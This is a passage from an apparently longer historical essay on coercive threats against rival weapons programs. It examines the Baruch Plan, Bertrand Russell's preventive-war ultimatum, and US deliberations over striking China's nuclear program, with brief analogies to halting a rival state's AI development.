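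A state might instead threaten to bomb a program. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) gathered cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Including attacks that were only considered was a good choice, because a list of bombings alone would leave out governments that weighed an attack and held back. They found that states were more likely to attack when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them.

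If that holds for AI, B should judge A's threat partly by how dangerous A believes B's program to be. But the study covers facilities in states without nuclear weapons. An attack on data centers in China or the United States would risk nuclear retaliation, and it would be rash to assume that governments would be equally undeterred by that risk. The study also explains when states attack but doesn't test whether threatening to attack makes the target stop. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials. Not all of these attacks were failed threats, because a state that attacks without first making a demand is practicing denial.

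### Whether compellence is harder than deterrence

Sechser compares the 41% success rate for compellence with two earlier estimates for extended deterrence, in which a state threatens force to protect another state. Paul Huth found that such threats worked about 59% of the time, and Vesna Danilovic found 50% among great powers. The difference fits Schelling's prediction that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser calls this conclusion tentative, and the evidence may not support even a tentative conclusion.

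The two deterrence studies count only crises, in which a state already seemed ready to challenge the deterring state. They leave out governments that never considered attacking because they knew the consequences. Deterrence works best in those cases, so the true success rate could be far above 59%. It could also be lower. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein objected that many of the successes in Huth's earlier work with Bruce Russett involved ambiguous challenges or none at all, and a state that never meant to attack wasn't deterred. Successful compellence is easier to identify than successful deterrence because a target that complies has to do something visible.

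Success rates also depend on how partial compliance is scored. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which covers 1895 to 1985, treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure, whereas Sechser's 41% does not count partial compliance toward success. Scholars also sometimes disagree about whether a threat was compellent or deterrent. Washington saw its threats over Taiwan in the 1950s as deterrent, but Lebow and Stein argued that Beijing saw them as an attempt to force it to accept the division of China.

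So many cases are missing or disputed that the gap between 41 and 59 doesn't show that compellence is harder, let alone by how much. Miller's work is better evidence because the coercer and the penalty stay the same, and it supports Schelling's claim. But the states that Washington failed to stop were probably more determined than the ones it deterred, which may account for much of the difference.

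## The Baruch Plan and the American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years after August 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union worked to build its own. Few cases are a closer parallel to demanding that a rival halt AI development. The United States had a clear lead in a weapon that many people expected to decide the next war, and that lead was bound to end. The United States offered to give up its bombs under an international agreement, which the Soviet Union blocked, but it never used threats to make the Soviet Union stop its bomb program.

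American officials disagreed about how long their nuclear lead would last. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, estimated three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who led the project that built the bomb, usually said twenty. President Truman believed Groves, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the period's lessons for governing later technologies. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

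In July 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson wanted to use the American lead by withholding cooperation on atomic energy until the Soviet Union liberalized its rule at home. This was a demand to change the nature of the regime, the hardest kind of demand on Alexander George's scale. By September Stimson had accepted that Moscow would refuse, and he instead proposed a covenant under which the Soviet Union would refrain from atomic development in return for the West sharing peaceful uses of atomic energy and promising not to use the bomb. His proposal included no inspections or penalties.

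Secretary of State James Byrnes at first took a hard line too, but found that the bomb didn't help him in negotiations with the Soviets. In December 1945 he brought a plan for international control to Moscow. Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it the next month.

### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to Baruch's speech

Byrnes now needed a detailed policy, and he asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, for one. The committee turned to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, a former head of the government's Tennessee Valley power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most to shape their plan. On 16 March the consultants finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

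The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. If governments could run their own uranium plants, an inspector who found one would still have to determine its purpose. So the consultants proposed giving all the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the mines, the refineries and the plants that could make bomb material, and any such plant outside its control would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also research weapons so it could recognize a secret program.

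The Authority's plants would be located in several countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own territory, no country would have a large head start.

Countries would still need fuel for civilian reactors, so the consultants relied on "denaturing", which meant adding another isotope to uranium or plutonium to make it much harder to use in a bomb. Groves and other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical.

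Acheson's committee saw "little hope" in a treaty that only outlawed atomic weapons, according to its covering letter on the website Famous Trials. A system of control would take time to build, and one country had to make the first concession. Oppenheimer and the other consultants acknowledged that knowledge was part of the American monopoly, and that sharing any of it could speed up a rival's program. They therefore wanted the United States to hand over its information and plants in stages, and its bombs last.

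The American proposals did not specify when the United States would stop making new bombs. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Tolman on the immediate cessation of bomb manufacture* (2012) describes a 1946 memo by Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised the American delegation, on whether the country should stop at once. Production continued throughout the talks.

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. By the time he spoke to the commission on 14 June, he had revised the plan to leave most mining and refining to private companies and to make punishment for violations central. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

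Baruch named five offenses in his speech, the text of which is in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). They were:

- possessing or using a bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing the Authority's property
- interfering with its work
- running dangerous projects without its license

Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty for these offenses. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters because he thought there would be no time to argue. Once the Authority had plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

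The United States would give up its bombs last. Other countries first had to agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the Authority everything it knew about production. Meanwhile, one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's.

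The sequencing of a bargain is the order in which the parties carry out their parts. Baruch's plan is an early example of asymmetric sequencing, in which the target must stop first, or alone, while the coercer continues.

### Gromyko's reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing almost the reverse order. His draft convention, which the United Nations published five days later, banned the production and use of atomic weapons. States would have to destroy their existing bombs, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the great powers would keep their veto. Other delegates said their governments approved of Baruch's proposals, according to an account that Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled to Washington.

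In July Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, because only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he also said the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanction against itself. According to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, the delegate Eelco van Kleffens replied by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

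Each plan required the other side to give up its main advantage first, which was the bomb for the United States and secrecy for the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, criticized the American plan on these grounds. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, which were that the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch was asking it to show both cards before the United States decided whether to go on playing. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process.

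Zaidi and Dafoe describe the survey as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have taken the information and then abandoned the plan after giving up very little. Inspectors' reports could also have helped American planners choose targets for an attack on the Soviet program. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring thorough enough to satisfy Washington without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence.

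Some American officials doubted that inspection could work at all. One paper, later published in the State Department's historical series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, found no realistic system of inspection yet. It still urged the government to keep looking for one, on the grounds that the alternative was sure to be an arms race.

Baruch spent much of the summer arguing about the veto, which probably mattered less than he thought. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond without the Security Council's permission, even by going to war. Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, so he had little room to compromise.

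In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's cables to show that the Soviet position shifted somewhat in the autumn. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then proposed permanent international control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved the idea on 9 November. Holloway cautions that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

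The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Its report kept the order of steps Baruch wanted. The commission concluded that a ban on atomic weapons was essential, but only as part of a wider treaty on control. Gromyko reported this conclusion to Moscow in a telegram now in the Wilson Center's archive. The abstentions were enough to stop the plan because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

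The plan had failed by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history. In 1947 Oppenheimer asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Whether this was compellence

Compellence requires a threat, and Baruch made none against a country that declined to join. His penalties were for governments that accepted the treaty and then broke it, so they were meant to deter cheating. He also set no deadline. The Soviet Union could refuse and keep building its bomb at no greater risk than before. In the earlier inequality, pC was close to zero, so almost any loss from complying made refusal the better choice.

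The Baruch Plan is better described as an offer from a much stronger state, although it may have carried an implicit threat. In May 1946 Time reported that American officials saw their country's possession of the bomb as one restraint on Soviet power politics. Molotov treated the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly and warned in October that other countries might produce atomic bombs too, "and perhaps something else". But possession of an arsenal does not specify what a rival has to do or what will happen if it refuses.

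One view is that the offer was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report believed their plan could work. Influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up, which holders of such an advantage rarely do. A later study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee called the Baruch Plan an "early, serious attempt" at international control.

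The other view is that the plan would have locked in the American lead. Baruch and his associates thought it contained the largest concessions the United States could safely make, and they preferred no deal to a weaker one. They expected the country to dominate atomic weapons for decades if there was no deal. By mid-1946, the administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Soviet Union was doing the same and also wanted to learn about the American program.

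Both views can be right, since they mostly describe different people. The consultants wrote a sincere plan, and Baruch changed it so that the United States would lose little if it failed. Moscow could not see anyone's motives and had to judge the plan by its terms, which required the Soviet Union to give up its secrecy before the United States disarmed. Baruch told the commission that before a country gave up a winning weapon, "it must have more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union could have made the same objection to giving up its secrecy. Baruch's plan solved this commitment problem only for the United States. The 2026 LessWrong essay *you need to know about the baruch plan*, which draws lessons for AI, calls the American commitment to disarm later a "pinky promise".

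There is only weak evidence that the plan failed because of its asymmetric sequencing. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had started a crash program to build the bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned it. Stalin would probably have rejected a fairer plan as well. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough equality between the two powers. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

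The case shows how hard it is to design a fair order of steps when one side has the weapon and the other doesn't. AI could make this harder in one respect, because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. A state that halts its AI program might therefore give up more with every year of the halt.

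### The people who wanted an ultimatum

The best-known advocate of threatening the Soviet Union was Bertrand Russell, a British philosopher with a reputation as a pacifist. He wanted a world government with its own armed force, and he saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle. In a letter of 1 September 1945, he said that the world could be saved only if America went to war with Russia within two years and used the bomb to set up a world empire, though he added that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

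By October Russell was advocating a conditional version. In the magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed that the United States lead a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. If Moscow still refused after time for reflection, war would be justified, and "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find", as Blitz quotes him in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*

Russell stated the ultimatum most plainly in a speech to the Royal Empire Society in London on 3 December 1947. He said an alliance against atomic war should invite Russia to join on agreed terms and tell it that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think Russia would give way. Perkins (1994) collected more than a dozen such statements in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* and found that Russell publicly held until 1947 that the threat would probably work.

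Russell then lost confidence that the threat would work. In March 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he still recommended it but gave no opinion on whether Moscow would comply. On 5 May he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American who had proposed compulsory inspection: "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

Russell also acknowledged in his letter to Marseille how destructive the war would be. Military strategists had told him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe as far as the Straits of Dover. The first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe, because Russia would be out of reach. He thought that most of the region's educated people would die in labor camps and that the damage would last for centuries. Russell still believed that war would be worthwhile "even at such a price", though he preferred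 to wait a few years until the West could defend itself.

In November 1948 Bertrand Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. Time later quoted him as saying that the West must either "have a war against Russia before she has the atom" or submit. Russell denied that he had urged immediate war. Perkins notes that Russell's answer at the school began with the condition that Soviet aggression continued.

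Scholars still disagree about what to call Russell's policy. Perkins describes it as conditional advocacy of preventive war. Blitz says that Russell threatened war to prevent it, and contrasts him with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly asked why the United States should wait until tomorrow to bomb the Soviet Union. No Soviet concession would have satisfied von Neumann. Russell's proposal was compellence, since the Soviet Union could have avoided war by complying. The proposal set no date for compliance, but the first Soviet bomb would have served as the deadline.

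The philosopher Douglas Lackey objects that the condition meant little, because demanding that the Soviet Union surrender its sovereignty was almost a call for war. Perkins replies that the Soviet Union would have lost only its right to arm and make war, and could have remained socialist. Perkins is right about the terms as Russell wrote them, but Stalin would have had to trust an American-led confederation to demand nothing more, and Russell said little about why Stalin should.

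Groves is harder to classify. In January 1946 he gave Congress two alternatives: an enforceable agreement to outlaw atomic weapons, or "an exclusive supremacy in the field" for the United States and its dependable allies. If atomic weapons were to exist, he said, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". He was arguing for staying ahead, but he made no demand on Moscow and set no deadline.

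Groves also tried to deny rivals uranium by buying up the world's supply, and in December 1945 he claimed that an Allied trust controlled 97% of global output. He and others wrongly thought the Soviet Union lacked enough high-grade ore for a quick program. Their mistake shows the risk of estimating a rival's progress from the supplies it appears to lack.

Several other Americans wanted to use force or threaten it. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1947, the political theorist James Burnham proposed subversion, followed by air strikes if that failed. The military analyst George Eliot proposed the clearest ultimatum in *If Russia Strikes* (1949), which called on the United States to bomb Soviet atomic facilities if Moscow refused to accept the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that year.

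George Kennan, the diplomat who proposed containing Soviet expansion, thought threats of this kind would backfire. He argued in 1947 that Soviet leaders responded flexibly to political realities but cared about prestige, so a blunt threat could prevent them from yielding even when they knew they should. He wanted demands that let them comply without losing much face. Schelling later made the same point about compellence in general. Blitz considers it a weakness of Russell's work that Russell never answered Kennan.

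### Why Washington did not threaten

The United States had very few bombs: about 7 in January 1946, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. These numbers were kept secret even from war planners. One military committee assumed in January 1946 that the Air Corps had 196 bombs, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few there were. The military also had trouble assembling and delivering the bombs. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces estimated how many they needed, and Groves called the number excessive in a memo reproduced in Groves and Norstad (1945), *Atomic Bomb Production*.

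Soviet armies could also have retaliated without atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had kept 175 divisions after the war, while the Western powers had about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in Western Europe outside Britain. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that in a general war, Soviet forces would probably have occupied much of Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year, and that millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies would have died. The figures are crude, but an atomic attack would have put America's allies in Western Europe at risk, so the threat of one was less believable than the American monopoly suggests.

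A more limited strike on the Soviet atomic program would have required locating its facilities, which were widely scattered, and American planners had great difficulty finding targets. Without that information, the United States could not have been sure that force would stop the program, or that the Soviet Union had obeyed an order to stop.

Poor intelligence also made an ultimatum seem unnecessary. Officials who believed Groves's estimate thought the monopoly would last many years. One war plan assumed that it would probably last until 1956, and many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a program to detect Soviet tests. They worried more about Soviet expansion, which they hoped to contain with alliances and economic aid. Because they expected the lead to last, they lacked the main reason to exploit it quickly. A government leading in AI could make the same mistake, given how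 widely estimates of the current American lead vary.

Finally, Americans did not want another major war. The public had pressed for rapid demobilization, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack would violate the country's principles. It is hard to say how much these moral objections mattered by themselves, because a threat was also risky and seemed unnecessary. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) examines why the United States did not use force to remain the only nuclear power.

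Preventive war attracted more support after the monopoly ended. *Newsweek* reported in February 1950 that some members of Congress had begun to speculate about what had been "an almost forbidden subject". In "A 'Wasting Asset'", the historian Marc Trachtenberg traces official concern about the shrinking American advantage from 1949 to 1954.

In April 1950, NSC-68, a central statement of American Cold War strategy, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. It argued that responsibility for such an attack would be "morally corrosive" and that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt the war was just. The Soviet Union had the bomb by then, so an attack would also have been dangerous. But NSC-68 also argued that even a victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict, and that a satisfactory international order would be difficult to create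 afterward.

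## American pressure on China's nuclear program, 1953–1964

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. In the decade before, President Eisenhower had threatened China with nuclear weapons, and Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had sought Soviet help against its nuclear program and considered bombing its facilities. But as far as the declassified record shows, the United States never told China to stop building the bomb or said what would happen if it refused.

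### Nuclear threats and Mao's decision

The American nuclear threats of the 1950s concerned disputes other than China's nuclear program. President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 wanting to end the Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops had been fighting since 1950. In May, Secretary of State Dulles told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that if the armistice talks failed, the United States would probably fight harder and over a wider area. Dulles apparently expected the hint to reach Beijing. This was compellence, since Washington wanted China to settle. The two sides signed an armistice in July, and Eisenhower later credited the danger of atomic war. The evidence for that is poor, because Nehru denied passing on any threat and China had already made its main concession, over prisoners of war, in March.

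In September 1954 China shelled Nationalist-held Quemoy, and that December the United States signed a defense treaty with Taiwan. The following March, Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". When China shelled Quemoy again in August 1958, the United States sent warships, along with artillery that could fire atomic shells. Both times it wanted to deter an attack on Taiwan and the offshore islands.

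Mao Zedong and other party leaders approved a nuclear weapons program on 15 January 1955, during the first Taiwan crisis. *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), a history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, traces the decision largely to American threats. Burr and Richelson (2000) draw on that history in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* but add that Mao also wanted the prestige that even a few weapons would bring. Burr (2014) writes in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* that the crisis had "central importance", and quotes what Mao told the Politburo in April 1956: "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing".

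Chinese archives suggest that Mao's interest in nuclear weapons began before the crisis. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, report that the head of the party's secret service began recruiting overseas Chinese nuclear scientists after August 1946. In early 1950 Stalin showed Mao a film of the first Soviet test, and Mao became more determined that China should have its own bomb. He asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help in October 1954. The party leaders met in January 1955 because geologists had found uranium, and Mao told them that Soviet assistance now made success possible.

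Eisenhower's remark about bullets came two months after that meeting, so it can't have caused the decision. The earlier threats could have contributed, and Mao's words in 1956 suggest that they did. Most likely he already wanted a bomb and the threats made it seem more urgent. Burr and Richelson think the second crisis and the nuclear weapons the United States had placed on Taiwan then made him surer of his choice. A coercer that has threatened a target over other disputes may therefore find it harder to stop the target's weapons program later. Those threats give the target a reason to want the weapon, which raises S in the earlier inequality, what the target gives up by stopping.

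### What Soviet help gave and what its loss cost

The Soviet Union had much more influence over the Chinese program than the United States did, because it was supplying the program. Khrushchev at first tried to talk Mao out of seeking nuclear weapons, saying that Soviet weapons already protected China. But he wanted Mao's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin, so he offered a small research reactor. Shen and Xia argue that he went further in 1957 for much the same reason, after rivals in Moscow had tried to remove him and Mao had backed him. On 15 October 1957 the two governments signed an agreement under which the Soviet Union would supply uranium enrichment equipment and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. Even then, Soviet specialists in China could explain only a bomb design from 1951.

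Khrushchev regretted the agreement within a year. Mao had shelled Quemoy in 1958 without consulting him, which raised the risk of war with the United States. China was also slow to hand over an unexploded American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study, and when it did, a crucial part of the guidance system was missing. The model bomb sat in guarded railcars for months while Moscow gave no order to send it.

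In June 1959 the Soviet leadership told China in its *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1959) that it would withhold a model atomic bomb and the bomb's technical data. It said that Western governments might find out about the transfer, which would endanger the talks on a nuclear test ban. Moscow offered to reconsider in about two years, but by 23 August 1960 it had withdrawn every Soviet specialist from the Chinese nuclear industry.

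The Soviet Union had promised to help China build 30 nuclear industrial projects. Shen and Xia report that only nine were complete by September 1960 and that nine had to shut down entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), an American intelligence estimate that the State Department later published, judged that China had slowed its work "materially since 1960".

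None of these sources gives the delay in years, but the Soviet letter allows a rough estimate. In that letter, from June 1959, the Soviets predicted that China would need at least two more years to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb explode. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou first produced satisfactory weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, about two and a half years after the earliest date the letter implied. The loss of Soviet help probably explains only part of this gap, because the prediction was a minimum and China was also suffering in those years from the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign.

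Soviet aid had also saved China a great deal of time. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without it. After the letter arrived, Chinese leaders planned to develop a bomb by themselves in eight years, and they did it in a little over five. They code-named the project 596, after the year and month of the letter.

Shen and Xia think Khrushchev at first meant the suspension as a warning, and he privately made further nuclear aid depend on better relations. But the letter set no condition that China could meet to get the model bomb. In practice the cutoff denied China further aid after it had acquired most of the knowledge it needed. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision a "blunder" because it was too late to stop the program and left Moscow without leverage.

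### Kennedy's search for a partner

President Kennedy appears to have been more alarmed by China's nuclear program than the Eisenhower administration, which had made threats over Taiwan. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the 1960s. On 10 January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president wanted to be ready to act against China "unless they agreed to desist from further efforts in this field". This has the form of a compellent threat, but Bundy was speaking to another American official, and Burr and Richelson describe no message to Beijing that repeated it.

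Kennedy hoped that the Soviet Union, by now quarrelling openly with China, would help. On 22 January he told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the test-ban talks was to halt or delay the Chinese program. The next day Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, wrote to him that Washington and Moscow could together "compel China to stop nuclear development", by threatening to destroy its facilities if necessary. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes his letter.

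A treaty could not bind China unless China signed it. Kennedy thought that if both superpowers gave up testing, they could use the agreement to press China to do the same. In February the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how to bring China into a test ban. The options in their April reply included propaganda campaigns, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air strikes on nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The reply also listed inducements such as trade, food aid and membership of international organizations.

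General Curtis LeMay, who had favored using force against the Soviet program in the 1940s, signed the covering memo. Even he thought open military force "unrealistic", because China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it. The United States would also risk retaliation and a wider war if it acted alone. But he thought air strikes might make China acquiesce quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated.

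The Soviet Union would not cooperate. In May the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, refused to discuss China with Bundy and complained about an American plan for a NATO missile force that would include West Germany. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up that force as part of a deal, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that too many allies had a stake in it. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reports that William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, raised the possibility of an "accidental drop" at a White House meeting on 21 June, presumably meaning a bombing that the two superpowers could pass off as a mistake.

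Later that month the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested to Kennedy that they join the Russians in sending China a note. Depending on its wording, the note could have been the demand that Washington never made. It needed a Soviet signature. Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban and find out what else Khrushchev might accept. Kennedy instructed him to ask whether Khrushchev would take action to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development, or would accept American action. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant an attack.

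Khrushchev deflected when Harriman raised China's nuclear program. He told Harriman that having the bomb would make China "more restrained", since countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and he could hardly risk being caught conspiring with the Americans against another communist state. Harriman did negotiate the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited all nuclear tests except those underground. China did not sign it and tested its bomb in the atmosphere in 1964.

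### Plans for an attack and the case against one

After Khrushchev's refusal, American officials considered attacking without Soviet help. On 31 July 1963 William Bundy, a senior Pentagon official and McGeorge Bundy's brother, asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb the Chinese facilities with conventional weapons. The Chiefs finished the plan in December, but it required so many sorties that they proposed studying a nuclear attack as well.

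In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington and offered commandos for raids on China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear complex at Baotou without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba, which he blamed on planning based on hope rather than realism. The CIA and Taiwan nevertheless agreed to study raids by sabotage teams.

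Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, compared four methods of attack in a top-secret study of April 1964. Burr and Richelson reconstruct his findings from other documents:

| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| American air attack | Complete destruction would take too many sorties |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan lacked the means, and the United States could not hide its help |
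| Ground attack by agents inside China | The United States had no suitable agents there |
| Air drop of a 100-man team from Taiwan | The team could do great damage but not destroy a facility completely |

Robert Johnson estimated that even a successful attack would delay China's nuclear program by only four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground with better air defenses, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He saw some benefits, mainly that India and perhaps Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. If Washington did act, he thought a covert operation was the most politically feasible option, but he preferred to reserve it for a case of open Chinese aggression.

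Robert Johnson also warned that the United States might not have found all the targets. American analysts believed that Baotou contained a plutonium reactor and that plutonium would fuel the first Chinese bomb, but Baotou had no such reactor and the bomb used enriched uranium. Johnson himself thought the Lanzhou enrichment plant might never be finished, when it was already working. A raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou untouched. An ultimatum would have suffered from the same lack of knowledge, because Washington could have demanded that China close a reactor that did not exist and would have had no reliable way to check what else was running.

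Robert Johnson's more basic objection was that the Chinese bomb did not justify such risks. In studies completed in 1963, he argued that the bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China but China could not devastate the United States. He therefore thought Chinese leaders would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his judgment that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry".

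That title probably overstates the study's influence. Rusk liked Robert Johnson's work and sent a short summary of it to President Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy in November 1963. Burr and Richelson could not establish whether the president saw the full study of an attack. The president had other reasons for caution, including an election in November 1964 and his wish to keep China out of the war in Vietnam.

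Some officials in Washington did not find the analysis reassuring. McGeorge Bundy thought a summary of it played down the political consequences of a Chinese bomb. A Pentagon report of October 1964, which Burr calls an outlier, assumed that China's arsenal would grow quickly and warned that by 1980 a serious conflict could kill 100 million Americans. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected after the test that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. He also thought Robert Johnson had given too little weight to how an attack might discourage other countries from seeking the bomb.

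Burr and Richelson conclude that the officials who predicted Chinese caution were far more accurate than those who feared the worst. The concern that other countries would also seek nuclear weapons is harder to dismiss, since India, which had fought a border war with China in 1962, tested a nuclear device in 1974.

The State Department had meanwhile been trying to reduce what China would gain from a test, an approach that required nothing from Beijing. In 1961 one official proposed encouraging India to test first, but Rusk rejected the idea because it would spread nuclear weapons further. He did approve a partly covert propaganda campaign to persuade Asians that the Chinese program was behind schedule and that American power was still overwhelming.

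By September 1964, satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur in western China. On 4 September William Bundy, now at the State Department, suggested that Rusk use a speech to hint at preventive action. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack, stir fears of war abroad and give Beijing a justification for its program. His first objection reflects a conflict between compellence and denial, because a target has to know about a threat before it can comply, but a state planning a raid wants surprise.

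On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers decided that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson approved the decision the same day. The decision left open an attack if war broke out for some other reason, and joint measures with the Soviet Union, including a warning to China against testing. McGeorge Bundy therefore approached Dobrynin again on 25 September. Dobrynin seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either superpower. Three weeks later China exploded its device and promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

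### Whether Washington tried compellence

For almost two years, American officials discussed compelling China to end its nuclear program, but they did not attempt it. Burr and Richelson describe no American demand that Beijing end the program. The United States could have made one at the ambassadors' talks in Warsaw, which the two governments held because they had no formal relations, but this seems unlikely, since American officials were still debating in September 1964 whether even to hint at force in a speech.

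Chinese leaders nevertheless had reason to suspect an attack. Kennedy said publicly in August 1963 that he would like to take steps against the prospect of a nuclear-armed China. That autumn the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that the president's inner circle had agreed in principle to prevent a Chinese bomb by any means. But Beijing could not learn from either statement what it had to shut down, by when, how to prove it had done so, or what it would get in return. China could not comply with terms it never received, so its nuclear test in October 1964 does not count as a failure of compellence.

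If the United States had actually demanded that China end its nuclear program, its assurance that it would leave China alone in return would have been especially hard to believe. The United States recognized Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan as the government of China, and Chiang still hoped to retake the mainland. If Mao gave up the bomb, he would be trusting the main ally of his enemy in an unfinished civil war. An ultimatum would also have strengthened his argument that China needed the bomb to avoid being bullied. The threat itself was doubtful too, because American officials had concluded that carrying it out without other countries would be dangerous and might not work.

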